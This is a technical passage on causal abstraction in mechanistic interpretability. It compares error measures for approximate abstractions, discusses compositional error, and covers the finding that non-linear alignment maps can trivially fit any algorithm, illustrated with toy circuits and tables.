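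The *intervention distribution* comes from the test set, so it gives no weight to unnatural settings of the swapped part and weights the natural ones by how often the sources produce them. In the toy pair, S = 1 gets half the weight only because four of the eight inputs produce it. Testing only pairs for which the right answer changes departs further from the formula, because the choice of base then depends on the source.

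How much these choices matter in practice depends on how drastic the interventions are. Asiaee kept the model and circuit fixed and varied the probability of swapping each coordinate and the measure of disagreement, using a 0-or-1 loss and capped versions of two graded distances. At swap probabilities of up to 0.2, the fidelity estimates were all between 0.94 and 0.99, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the choice of distance made no detectable difference. At 0.5 the intervals separated. The intervention distribution can also affect which components a researcher identifies as important. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Small this set of components changed with the amount of noise used to corrupt the input.

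IIA is stricter than the definitions above only in how it matches contexts. Both models have to run on the same base input, so nobody can lower the error by pairing inputs differently.

### Combining approximation with abstraction

Physicists arrive at the ideal gas law in two steps. They treat particles as colliding without friction, which is an approximation, and then replace the particles' average kinetic energy with a temperature, which is an abstraction. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern ask how the error behaves when the two steps are combined, and whether every approximate abstraction can be broken down into such steps.

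The easier order is to abstract first and then approximate. If H is an exact τ-abstraction of L, and a simpler high-level model H′ is within α of H, then H′ is a τ-α approximate abstraction of L. Translating the outcome in L gives exactly the state that H predicts, and H′ predicts a state at most α away from it. The bound stays at α because both comparisons measure distance between high-level states.

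In the order of the gas example, the approximation comes first. Let L′ be the real system and L an idealised version of it whose states are always within α of those of L′, and let H be an exact τ-abstraction of L. The α is now a distance between low-level states, while the error of H is a distance between high-level states, and the two may be on quite different scales. The state map can also magnify a difference. The guarantee is therefore an error of at most kα, where

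k = max over i and u of d_H( τ(L′(u, i)), τ(L(u, i)) ) ÷ d_L( L′(u, i), L(u, i) ).

The subscripts show which level each distance belongs to, and pairs of identical low-level states can be left out. The factor k is the largest ratio by which the state map τ stretches the difference between the idealised and real outcomes. If τ rounds numbers down to a multiple of ten, then 29 and 30 become 20 and 30, and a difference of 1 grows to 10. Averaging is much safer, because if no unit in a layer is off by more than α, the layer's average isn't either. So k is at most 1 when the low-level distance is the largest difference in any unit. State maps that turn activations into True or False at a threshold are closer to the rounding case, since a tiny change near the threshold can reverse the value.

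Conversely, an approximate abstraction cannot always be split into two separate steps. In one of their counterexamples, three bits, A, B and C, are all 0 unless someone intervenes. The high-level model records whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C. The allowed interventions set A alone or B alone. None of them fixes the value of either comparison, so each translates into no intervention on the high-level model, which still predicts (0, 0). But setting B to 1 gives (1, 1), which is √2 away from the prediction. To make the high-level model exact, the low-level equations would have to keep all three bits equal after every allowed intervention. A would then have to depend on B and B on A, which is a loop that their models exclude.

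Changing the high-level equations instead can fail for a similar reason. Suppose X₁ determines X₂, which determines X₃, and the high-level model merges X₁ and X₃ into one variable and keeps X₂ as another. Each high-level variable then affects the other, so no high-level model without loops can reproduce these effects exactly, even though the state map computes each high-level variable from its own separate group of low-level variables.

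Deciding whether a given approximate abstraction can be split is a problem in nondeterministic polynomial time (NP). Roughly, one can check a proposed split quickly relative to the number of interventions and contexts, but finding one may take a long search. However, if each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, a split with the approximation at the low level always exists. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern build it efficiently by running the high-level model for each context and intervention and choosing a low-level state that translates into the result. The theorem doesn't limit how far the rebuilt low-level model may be from the original, so it gives little reason to think that the original system is *nearly* one that the high-level model describes exactly.

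For the toy pair, the rebuilt model can be the network with its output equation changed to o = h1 + c for all settings. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of this model. The actual network's output differs from the model's by 1 whenever h1 and h2 differ, so α is 1. The state map copies the output, so k is also 1, and the bound kα equals the worst-case error found above. No split exists at the high level, because the settings (1, 1) and (1, 2) both translate into S = 1 but give different outputs on the same input. The only available approximation therefore removes the comparison between h1 and h2, which the actual network carries out on every run.

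## Compositional error and other ways of scoring the diagram

Researchers often simplify a model in several steps, comparing each new model only with the one before it. They might cut the connections in a network that seem unimportant, then merge some of the units, and then describe the merged units with an algorithm. Comparing models this way saves work, but is safe only if small errors in the steps guarantee a small error overall. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* could give such a guarantee for an approximation followed by an abstraction, but only with a correction factor, k. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) propose a measure under which the overall error is at most the sum of the errors of the steps, with no correction factor. They call this property *compositionality*.

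### How two small errors make a large one

Their example is a room with two air conditioners. The variables A₁ and A₂ are the settings, from 1 to 100, and T is the temperature, also on a scale from 1 to 100. Every setting is equally likely, and the probability that T equals n is proportional to

- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first is at 100, and
- 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting.

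Call this model M. A simpler model, M′, leaves out the second air conditioner's effect on the temperature, and a still simpler one, M″, leaves out both effects. Each otherwise matches the probabilities in the model before it as closely as it can. Suppose someone sets both air conditioners to 100. The three models then make these predictions:

| | M | M′ | M″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 1 | 39% | 17% | 1.2% |
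| Temperature above 4 | 13% | 2% | 0.02% |

(Rischel and Weichwald give 0.01% instead of 1.2%, but their own formulas lead to about 1.2%.)

A common way to compare such predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution Q from a reference distribution P:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) ÷ Q(x) ).

The divergence is 0.22 for the step from M to M′ and 0.39 for the step from M′ to M″. These sum to 0.61, but the divergence between M and M″ is 1.52, because it weights each outcome's probability ratio by the outcome's probability in the reference model. M″ makes temperatures above 4 a hundred times less likely than M′ does, but M′ gives them a probability of only 2%, so this adds little to the divergence between M′ and M″. M gives them a probability of 13%, so their near disappearance in M″ adds much more when M is the reference.

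The total divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence of each step is small. One example uses three distributions over the positive whole numbers that fall off like 1/n², 1/n³ and 1/2ⁿ. The step from the first to the second has a finite divergence. The logarithm of the ratio between either of these two and the third grows roughly in proportion to n. The step from the second to the third weights this logarithm by 1/n³, so the terms shrink like 1/n² and have a finite sum. Going directly from the first to the third weights it by 1/n², so the terms shrink only like 1/n and the sum is infinite. By mixing the distributions, Rischel and Weichwald make the divergence of both steps as small as they like while the total stays infinite. They then cut off the tails to get examples with finitely many values, where the total is finite but as large as they like.

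This is a practical problem for anyone who has carefully validated M′ against M and wants to simplify M′ further. A small divergence between M′ and M″ would be only weak evidence that M″ describes the original system well.

### Models as objects, transformations as maps

Rischel and Weichwald use a little category theory to state what should add up. A category consists of *objects* and *maps* between them. Any map from X to Y and map from Y to Z must combine into a map from X to Z, and every object must have a map to itself that changes nothing.

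In one of the categories they use, the objects are finite sets and the maps are *probability kernels*. A kernel from X to Y gives, for each value in X, a probability distribution over the values in Y. An ordinary function is a kernel that always puts all the probability on one value. To combine a kernel f from X to Y with a kernel g from Y to Z, we add up over the values in between:

(g after f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) · f(y | x).

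This is matrix multiplication, with the probabilities as the entries.

The objects in the other category are causal models. Each model has an acyclic graph, finitely many values for each variable, and a kernel for each variable that gives its distribution for every combination of values of its direct causes. The models have no contexts, so the framework compares distributions and does not cover counterfactuals about individual cases.

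A map from a low-level model to a high-level one is a *model transformation*, which has three parts:

- The *variable map* assigns every low-level variable to a high-level variable, and every high-level variable gets at least one.
- A *measurement function* for each high-level variable calculates its value from the low-level variables assigned to it.
- An *intervention kernel* for each high-level variable gives, for every value it can have, a distribution over settings of those low-level variables.

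The measurement functions together act as the state map. The kernel is a version of the intervention distribution from *Approximate Causal Abstraction* and goes from high-level interventions to low-level ones. In the cholesterol example, it would specify how often doctors bring about a total of 170 through each diet. The error can be small if they prescribe only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, but it will be larger if they prescribe very different diets. Rischel and Weichwald prefer the kernel to a list of allowed interventions because a list can exclude interventions but cannot assign different probabilities to the ones it allows.

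Each high-level variable has its own kernel, so an intervention on several variables draws their low-level settings independently. The kernels can therefore favour natural states of each group of units, but they cannot ensure that the states drawn for different groups are ones that occur together.

### The distance and why it adds up

The measure of error starts from the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Suppose a fair coin decides whether to draw a value from distribution P or from distribution Q. The divergence is the average amount of information that the value gives about the result of the coin flip. With R as the average of the two distributions,

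JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) ÷ R(x) ) + ½ Σ Q(x) · log₂( Q(x) ÷ R(x) ).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no values in common. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* d is its square root.

For each high-level intervention, Rischel and Weichwald compare two distributions over high-level states. One comes from carrying out the intervention in the high-level model. To get the other, they draw a low-level setting from the kernel, run the low-level model, and apply the measurement functions. The error of the transformation f is the largest distance between the two:

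error(f) = max over V and v of d( P_H(V ← v), the distribution obtained through the low-level model ).

Here V can be any set of high-level variables, including the empty set, and v any combination of their values. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern calculate an error for each low-level realisation and then average the errors. Rischel and Weichwald instead mix the outcomes of all the realisations first and then compare the mixture with the high-level prediction.

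Under this definition, the total error is at most the sum of the individual errors because the distance has two properties. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. It also never grows when both distributions pass through the same kernel, because processing a value cannot add information about which distribution it came from. Similarly, if the output distributions of two kernels are at most ε apart for every fixed input, they are also at most ε apart when both kernels receive inputs drawn from the same distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence also never grows under processing, but it violates the triangle inequality.

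Now let f be a transformation from M to M′ and g one from M′ to M″, and consider any intervention on M″. Running M″ directly gives a result at most error(g) away from the result of going down to M′, running it, and coming back up. Suppose we then replace the run of M′ with a detour through M. This changes the result in M′ by at most error(f). Everything before and after the detour stays the same, and shared steps cannot enlarge the difference. By the triangle inequality,

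error(fg) ≤ error(f) + error(g),

where fg is f followed by g.

In the air-conditioner example, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole has an error of 0.37, which is below their sum of 0.42. These figures use natural logarithms; in bits, they are about 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45. The square root is necessary because without it the errors would be 0.04, 0.05 and 0.14, and the error of the whole would exceed the sum of the steps' errors.

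The guarantee covers only interventions that follow the combined kernel, which first picks a setting of M′ and then a setting of M that realises it. Other interventions on M may produce larger errors. The bound also becomes useless after many steps, because the distance in bits can never exceed 1. For example, ten steps with errors of 0.1 each give a bound of 1, which any pair of models would satisfy.

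### The toy pair

In the toy pair, the variable map must include h2, so we assign both hidden units, h1 and h2, to S. The measurement function still computes S from h1, and the inputs a, b and c are variables in both models. The kernel specifies which settings of h1 and h2 realise each value of S.

If the three realisations are equally likely, setting S to s makes the network return s + c with probability 1/3 and s + 1 − c with probability 2/3, while the algorithm always returns s + c. The divergence between these predictions is 0.459 bits, and the distance is 0.678. If the kernel uses only natural states, the two predictions match and the error is 0. More generally, the result depends on the share λ of realisations in which h1 and h2 differ.

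| λ | Expected error from the previous section | Divergence (bits) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.228 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.459 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel determines which interventions count, as the set of allowed interventions did in the exact definitions. Giving a setting zero probability has the same effect as removing it from the allowed set, so it needs the same justification. The square root also makes rare failures look bigger. If the units differ in one realisation out of a hundred, the distance is seven times the expected error.

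The error also depends on what counts as a variable. If c is a fair coin and both models treat it as random noise inside the output equation, the error is 0 for every kernel, because comparing distributions hides the network's check, as it did for exact transformations.

This measure handles at least one rival algorithm better than expected error did. The algorithm O = S, which ignores c, had a lower expected error than the correct sum when all realisations were equally likely. Under this measure its error is 1, because its output is always wrong when the only intervention is to fix c at 1.

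However, because only the largest error counts, an algorithm can lower its score by hedging, even if it then describes what the network does on its inputs less well. For example, suppose an algorithm returns S + c with probability three quarters and S + 1 − c otherwise. With all realisations equally likely, its largest error is 0.371, compared with 0.678 for the correct sum. The random algorithm is closer to the network when somebody sets S, but it is wrong a quarter of the time when the network runs normally, whereas the correct sum is never wrong then.

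### A guessing game

Rischel and Weichwald give the divergence a concrete meaning through a game with two players. The first player chooses an intervention and tells the second what it is. A coin flip, hidden from the second player, then decides whether the first player carries out the intervention on the real system or draws an outcome from the model. The second player sees the outcome and states a probability p that it came from the real system. She scores 1 + log₂ p if it did and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it did not. (The paper prints minus signs before the logarithms, which would reward her for being wrong.)

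If she can't tell the two sources apart, she should say ½, which scores 0. If she can always tell, she scores 1. Her best possible average score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real outcomes and the model's predictions.

In the toy case, the network can play the part of the real system. Suppose the first player sets S to 1, with c = 0 and all realisations equally likely. An output of 2 can only come from the network, so the second player says 1 and scores 1. An output of 1 comes from the algorithm three times as often as from the network, so she says ¼. She then scores −1 if the network produced it and 0.585 if the algorithm did. Her average score is

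½ · ( ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−1) ) + ½ · 0.585 = 0.459,

the divergence found above. If the kernel uses only natural states, she cannot do better than guess.

The game also allows for the fact that a reference model is usually imperfect itself. Let e(M) be the best average score against M for the worst intervention. If M′ is a transformation of M with error ε, and measuring and intervening on M′ works through M, then

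√e(M′) ≤ √e(M) + ε.

For example, if experiments show that √e(M) is 0.1 and the transformation has an error of 0.2, then √e(M′) is at most 0.3, and nobody has to repeat the experiments for M′. Rischel and Weichwald describe this connection to the real world only informally. The problem is smaller for neural networks, because the network is both the low-level model and the system under study. But the bound could help someone who replaces the network with a smaller circuit and then tests an algorithm only against that circuit.

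### Whether to choose a distance between outcomes

Rischel and Weichwald have two objections to measuring error by a distance between states, as Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern do. First, to define such a distance, a researcher must decide how much each high-level variable matters when she has only just invented those variables and is still comparing candidates. Second, she can choose sensibly only if she knows a lot about what the model is for, and in that case, they argue, she could skip the comparison with a reference model and test directly whether the abstract model recommends good actions for the task.

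Neither objection is decisive. Interpretability researchers usually start with a proposed algorithm whose variables already have a meaning. For an adder, they can reasonably say before any test that an error of 100 is worse than an error of 1. A constitution claim also requires that the model describe the mechanism, and testing the model on a single task does not show whether it does.

The Jensen–Shannon distance also has a drawback, because it depends only on probabilities and ignores how far apart the outcomes are. If the algorithm predicts 3 and the network returns 4, the distance is 1, the same as if the network had returned 4,000. This matters particularly for neural networks that involve no randomness, because once the inputs and the low-level setting are fixed, each prediction is a single state and the distance between two predictions is either 0 or 1. Any value in between has to come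 from the kernel or from treating something as random.

A distance between outcomes can also be compositional if no translation between models stretches distances. Rischel and Weichwald note that the Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance could replace the Jensen–Shannon distance, but their example shows how errors can then fail to add up. If two outcomes are 1 apart in one model and a translation sends them to outcomes that are 2 apart in the next, the translation doubles the error without adding any new disagreement. The same problem made the factor k necessary, and it goes away if k is at most 1.

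### Four ways round the diagram

Rischel and Weichwald's comparison begins with a high-level intervention and ends with a high-level outcome. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that a comparison can begin and end at either level, which gives four measures. The last column gives the largest Jensen–Shannon distance for the toy pair over all starting settings.

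| Measure | One route | The other route | Toy pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | run the low-level model, translate up | translate up, run the high-level model | 1 |
| Interventional information loss | run the low-level model | translate up, run the high-level model, translate down | 1 |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | run the high-level model | translate down, run the low-level model, translate up | 0.678 |
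| Interventional superresolution consistency | run the high-level model, translate down | translate down, run the low-level model | 0.678 |

The first two measures start from a setting of h1 and h2. For some settings, the network's output is certain to differ from the algorithm's, so the distance is 1. The other two start from a value of S and average over its realisations. Rischel and Weichwald's error follows the same routes as superresolution information loss, but with a kernel the researcher chooses. Zennaro and colleagues instead translate down with a standard matrix inverse that spreads the probability evenly over all realisations. They accept that this may make no physical sense. For a heated room, it would give a superheated corner as much weight as an even temperature.

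They prove that information loss is always at least as large as either kind of consistency, and that superresolution information loss is never larger than either. The election example shows how much the measures can differ. If a petition gets exactly 60 of 99 votes and the high-level model correctly predicts that it passes, there is no inconsistency. But translating "passes" back into vote totals gives every total from 50 to 99 the same probability, and the distance between that distribution and one that gives 60 a probability of 1 is 0.96.

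Whether a researcher minimises inconsistency or information loss affects which abstraction they choose. In one simulation, Zennaro and colleagues looked for the best link between a detailed model of lung cancer and a simple model with two variables, smoking and health. They picked one solution by minimising inconsistency and another by minimising information loss. The first was better for predicting the health index. With smoking set to 0, the probability of a positive index was 60.7% in the detailed model and 60.0% in the simple one, and with smoking set to 1 it was 79.7% in both. For the second solution, the corresponding figures were 41.3% and 49.8% with smoking set to 0, and 68.1% and 79.9% with smoking set to 1. The second solution was better when they fed the result back into the detailed model to predict car accidents.

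| Probability of a car accident | Detailed model | Via the most consistent solution | Via the solution with least information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking set to 0 | 67.9% | 25.6% | 42.7% |
| Smoking set to 1 | 76.6% | 34.1% | 68.0% |

Minimising information loss helped, but the prediction with smoking set to 0 was still 25 points too low. Even the best available solution by this measure can be poor.

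### The model that says nothing

Consistency alone is easy to achieve. In another of their examples, an abstraction of a lung-cancer model has an inconsistency of about 0.385, while a high-level model with only one possible state has an inconsistency of 0, because both routes always end in that state. Its error on Rischel and Weichwald's measure is also 0, since both distributions put all their probability on that state. For the toy pair, a one-state model would therefore score better than the algorithm whenever the kernel includes unnatural settings.

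A further simplification can also reduce the error. Compositionality limits how large the total error can be, but not how small, so a chain of abstractions can end with zero error if later steps discard everything the earlier models got wrong.

Information loss is meant to penalise this. The toy network's output can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. In an empty model, where every high-level variable has only one value, translating the high-level prediction down gives each output a probability of ¼, and the information loss is 0.741. The algorithm has no information loss on natural settings, so it correctly scores better than the empty model. But over all nine settings of the hidden units, the algorithm's information loss is 1, because it sometimes assigns probability 1 to a wrong output, and the empty model scores better. The measure therefore still depends on which interventions the researcher includes.

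Zennaro and colleagues compute the score over a set of pairs of intervened and observed variables, which they call an *assessment set*. The complete set contains every pair of non-empty, non-overlapping groups of high-level variables, so it grows exponentially with the number of variables. A *causal* set keeps only pairs in which the intervention can influence the outcome, and a *parental* set keeps only pairs that link variables to their direct causes. Researchers can also list the pairs they care about.

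A smaller set can work better for a particular purpose. In a second simulation, Zennaro and colleagues chose abstractions by minimising superresolution information loss over different sets, and used them to predict lung cancer after an intervention on a person's environment, which had three levels. The high-level model gave probabilities of 44.5%, 55.5% and 65.5%. The detailed model's corresponding figures were 19.4%, 27.1% and 43.8% with the causal set, and 56.3%, 73.0% and 80.7% with the smaller parental set. The parental set's figures were closer at every level. The larger set produced a compromise among many interventions, which served this one badly. For a constitution claim, though, a researcher cannot choose the set only by which prediction she needs, because the claim covers everything the proposed mechanism does.

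Compositionality also does not help with testing combinations of interventions. Errors add up when we pass from one model to another, but Zennaro and colleagues show that they do not combine this way within a model, either along a chain of mechanisms or across parallel ones. Each combined intervention creates a different modified model, so two interventions that score well separately may score poorly together.

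### Changing the environment, and composition without numbers

All these scores assume particular distributions for whatever is random. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* asks how bad the error can get if those distributions change. It considers a limited range 𝓔 of environments, between the single one of an exact transformation and the full range of a uniform one:

max over E in 𝓔 of Σ_i q(i) · D( τ( P_L(i) ), P_H( ω(i) ) ), with both distributions calculated in environment E.

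Here q(i) is the probability of low-level intervention i, and D is any measure of disagreement between distributions. The paper's method takes 𝓔 to be all environments within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the one observed in the data. The score takes the worst case over environments but averages over interventions, so the abstraction can fail badly on a rare intervention without raising the score much.

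This can expose an agreement that depends on a noise variable being equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose c is noise in both models, and the probability that c is 1 can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If the hidden units differ, the network returns the larger of its two possible outputs when c is 0, while the algorithm does so when c is 1. The models' probabilities of returning the larger output can then differ by up to 0.2 when c has the same bias in both. If the hidden units are equal, these probabilities match exactly.

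However, the definition lets the environments of the two models vary separately. The probability could then be 0.4 in the network and 0.6 in the algorithm, a disagreement of 0.2 even when h1 and h2 are equal. Natural and unnatural settings then have the same worst-case error, so the score no longer reveals the check. Separate environments make sense when researchers collect data for the two levels from different sources. When a network and an algorithm receive the same inputs, changing both environments together would be better.

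Lorenz and Tull (2026) also study composition, but for exact agreement. They define abstraction through *queries*, such as "set S and read off O", and require a commuting square for each one. These squares compose, so if a low-level model matches an intermediate model and the intermediate model matches a high-level one, the low-level model also matches the high-level one. Different notions of abstraction correspond to different choices of queries.

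Lorenz and Tull argue that translating queries downwards is usually more fundamental than translating individual interventions upwards, as ω does. In the toy pair, "set S" becomes "set h1 and h2", with the values left open. The square must then commute for all nine settings, and it does not. It does commute for interchange queries, which copy values from other inputs. Lorenz and Tull leave approximate versions to future work. One could probably add an error measure to their account by reusing Rischel and Weichwald's argument, as long as the distance satisfies the triangle inequality and shared steps cannot increase it, but would still have to decide which queries to score.

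The table below sets these measures beside interchange intervention accuracy and the measures in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*.

| Measure | What it compares | How it combines the results | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | outputs after a swap, as equal or unequal | average over bases and sources | the alignment, the inputs and the test for agreement |
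| Worst-case error | high-level states | maximum over contexts and interventions | a distance between states and the allowed interventions |
| Expected error | high-level states | average over contexts and realisations, then maximum over high-level interventions | a distance between states and the probabilities of contexts and realisations |
| Rischel and Weichwald's error | distributions of high-level states | maximum over sets of intervened variables and their values | the intervention kernel and which quantities count as variables |
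| Zennaro and colleagues' four measures | distributions at the end of two routes, at either level | usually the maximum over an assessment set | the routes, the assessment set and the way of translating down |
| Error in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* | distributions of high-level states in many environments | maximum over environments of the average over interventions | the range of environments, the probabilities of interventions and the measure of disagreement |

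## How the choice of mapping can lower the error

All the measures in the table above score an alignment that somebody has already chosen. In practice, researchers search for an alignment that makes the error small and report the error of the best one they find. Let φ be a map that turns the network's activations into coordinates standing for the algorithm's variables, and let Φ be the family of maps that the search covers. The reported number is then, at best,

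min over φ in Φ of error(φ).

Adding maps to Φ can lower this minimum but cannot raise it. A small error may therefore reflect a property of the network, or only the large number of maps in Φ.

### How a search trains a map

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions in a layer, so its maps are linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let φ be any invertible function of a layer's activations. A swap then encodes the base and the source, replaces some coordinates, and decodes the result:

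h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h_b) with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_s) ).

The researcher decides in advance how many coordinates each variable gets. For each training example she draws a base, one or more variables to swap, and a source for each variable, and the algorithm supplies the required answer y. Gradient descent then adjusts φ, but not the network's weights, to reduce the average of

−log p( y | h′ ),

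where p is the probability that the network gives to y when it continues from h′. A separate set of swaps supplies the IIA.

This loss depends only on the final answer. Nothing requires a variable's coordinates to hold only that variable's value, or limits what φ computes when encoding or what φ⁻¹ computes when decoding.

### A map that makes the comparison itself

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* contains a small circuit that shows the danger. The task is again to take two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The circuit computes D1 (whether the first pair matches) and D2 (the complete answer), each directly from the inputs. The output copies D2, and nothing uses D1. The proposed algorithm instead computes whether the first pair matches (B1) and whether the second pair matches (B2), then compares the two.

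An invertible map nevertheless connects the two. It sets B1 to D1, and sets B2 to 1 if D1 equals D2 and to 0 otherwise. To decode, it compares B1 with B2, which gives D2 back. Here is one swap:

| | D1 | D2 (the output) | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: only the first pair matches | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source: only the second pair matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base, with B2 from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

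The circuit now outputs "yes", as the algorithm does, although D2 was 0 in both runs. The 1 comes from the decoding step, which makes the comparison that the circuit would make if it implemented the algorithm. The same happens on every other swap, so IIA is 100%. Restricting the test to natural states would not change this result, because all four combinations of D1 and D2 occur on ordinary inputs.

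Linear maps do much worse here. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and the circuit answers "yes" when D2 is above 0.5. Swapping B2 along the best single direction then gives an IIA of 62.5%, compared with 50% for making no swap.

### The theorem and what it makes trivial

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable map exists for any algorithm that solves the task, provided that

- the inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images,
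- different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer,
- for every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes that answer strictly the most probable,
- the network has room for the algorithm, with one unit per variable in the right order and at least one spare unit in each layer, and
- the network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, one can choose an invertible map for each layer so that the network and the algorithm agree under every interchange intervention, including joint and recursive ones.

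The proof builds the maps layer by layer. Swaps can produce only countably many states, but a coordinate can take uncountably many real values, so the encoding can give each state its own number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole state. After a swap, the variable's coordinate identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base, which together determine the algorithm's answer.

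If no unswapped run produces this combination of coordinates, the decoding can map it to any activations. The proof chooses activations from which the network gives the required answer. Because the network is continuous, uncountably many nearby activations give the same answer, so there are enough to keep the map invertible. The resulting map is in effect a lookup table containing the right answer to every swap. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

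The claim that *some* invertible map makes an algorithm fit a network under interchange interventions becomes trivial by itself. Beckers and Halpern's thermostat and election could match because the only allowed intervention was to do nothing. Here the two models must agree on many interventions, but their agreement is still uninformative because the map can be chosen freely.

The theorem does not make every claim of abstraction trivial. It does not provide a linear map, and it does not guarantee that a search will find the map from limited data or that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. It also does not change the results for arbitrary settings of specified units, such as the toy algorithm's failure when h1 and h2 differ.

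The toy network does not satisfy the second assumption. If h1, h2 and c are treated as one layer, the inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0 give that layer the same values. A rival algorithm that first computes T = b + c and then returns a + T has T = 0 on the first input and T = 1 on the second, so no function of the layer can recover T. After a swap, the correct answer under the rival algorithm is a from the base plus b + c from the source. On half the inputs a + b is 1, and the layer's values are the same whichever of the two is 1. This happens in the base, the source or both in three quarters of the pairs, and on those pairs no map can get more than half of the answers right. The rival algorithm's IIA is therefore at most ¼ + ¾ · ½, or 62.5%, however complicated the map is, compared with 100% for the original algorithm.

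Larger networks may not discard information in this way. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct. They also ran 1,280,000 sampled inputs through a trained network with three hidden layers and found no two with the same activations.

### What the searches found

Sutter and colleagues compared three families of maps. The identity map assigns whole units to variables, and a greedy search picks the units. The linear maps are rotations or reflections, as in DAS. The non-linear maps are reversible residual networks (RevNets), neural networks that can be run backwards exactly.

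One task was to compare two pairs of objects, each a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was right more than 99% of the time. For two algorithms that check whether pairs match, linear maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest where the network uses the algorithms' variables. When the map was a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

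The search failed for a third algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first object and does the rest in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three families. When Sutter and colleagues trained the RevNet on only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 it did not exceed 55% even on its training data. They conclude that the RevNet was probably too small to represent the map that the theorem guarantees.

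The other main experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two people mentioned, and it outputs the other person's name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but RevNet maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for untrained models. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Linear maps came close to that level only once the model was fully trained.

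The perfect scores on untrained models do not follow from the theorem, since these models don't solve the task. These scores also don't establish an abstraction. An invertible map returns the original activations under the empty intervention, so the untrained model still gives its own answer, which is often wrong and therefore disagrees with the high-level model. An IIA calculated only from pairs of different sentences doesn't include this case, but reporting the network's ordinary accuracy beside the IIA would reveal the disagreement.

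### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, on the ground that networks store information linearly. There is some mechanical reason to expect this, since each unit receives a weighted sum of earlier activations. A later unit can therefore easily read a quantity that lies along a direction, while reading a nonlinear code takes additional units. The restriction also gives the right result for the circuit with D1 and D2.

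Allowing only linear maps can lead to the wrong conclusion about some networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. They store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, so several positions share one line and no rotation separates them. In 2025, the paper reported no known non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but most researchers were then searching with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues object that we cannot learn how a network encodes information from a method that presupposes the answer.

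Linear maps can also overfit. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that linear maps had a higher IIA than the network's accuracy, and Makelov and colleagues found effective directions in a layer with random weights. Evidence from the particular network should justify a restriction to linear maps, and the experiment still needs a control.

### Testing the map on new cases

A lookup table should fail on inputs it does not contain. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new, but their names could also occur in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues gave the two sets entirely different names, they found no alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably high. Both models had the same architecture and were tested with the same family of maps, so the difference in results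 is good evidence that training mattered.

Testing on new inputs does not catch every map that does too much of the computation. The map for D1 and D2 contains a general rule, so it works on any pair of objects for which the circuit works. It would pass a test on new objects even though the comparison happens in the map rather than in the circuit.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends a broader version of this reply. If a child passes the matching task with shapes and faces because she compares two judgements of sameness, she should also pass it with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. The paper recommends maps whose parts are native to how the system works, because only those are likely to predict what it will do on unfamiliar material. It cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict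 a language model's behaviour on changed versions of a task. Successfully predicting such behaviour is stronger evidence than a high IIA on more inputs of the same kind, since nobody fitted the map to the new behaviour.

### Charging for complexity

One could also penalise complicated maps. The results on Pythia suggest that such a penalty would reflect a real property of the model. The map needed for a perfect score became simpler during training, until RevNets with one or two layers sufficed.

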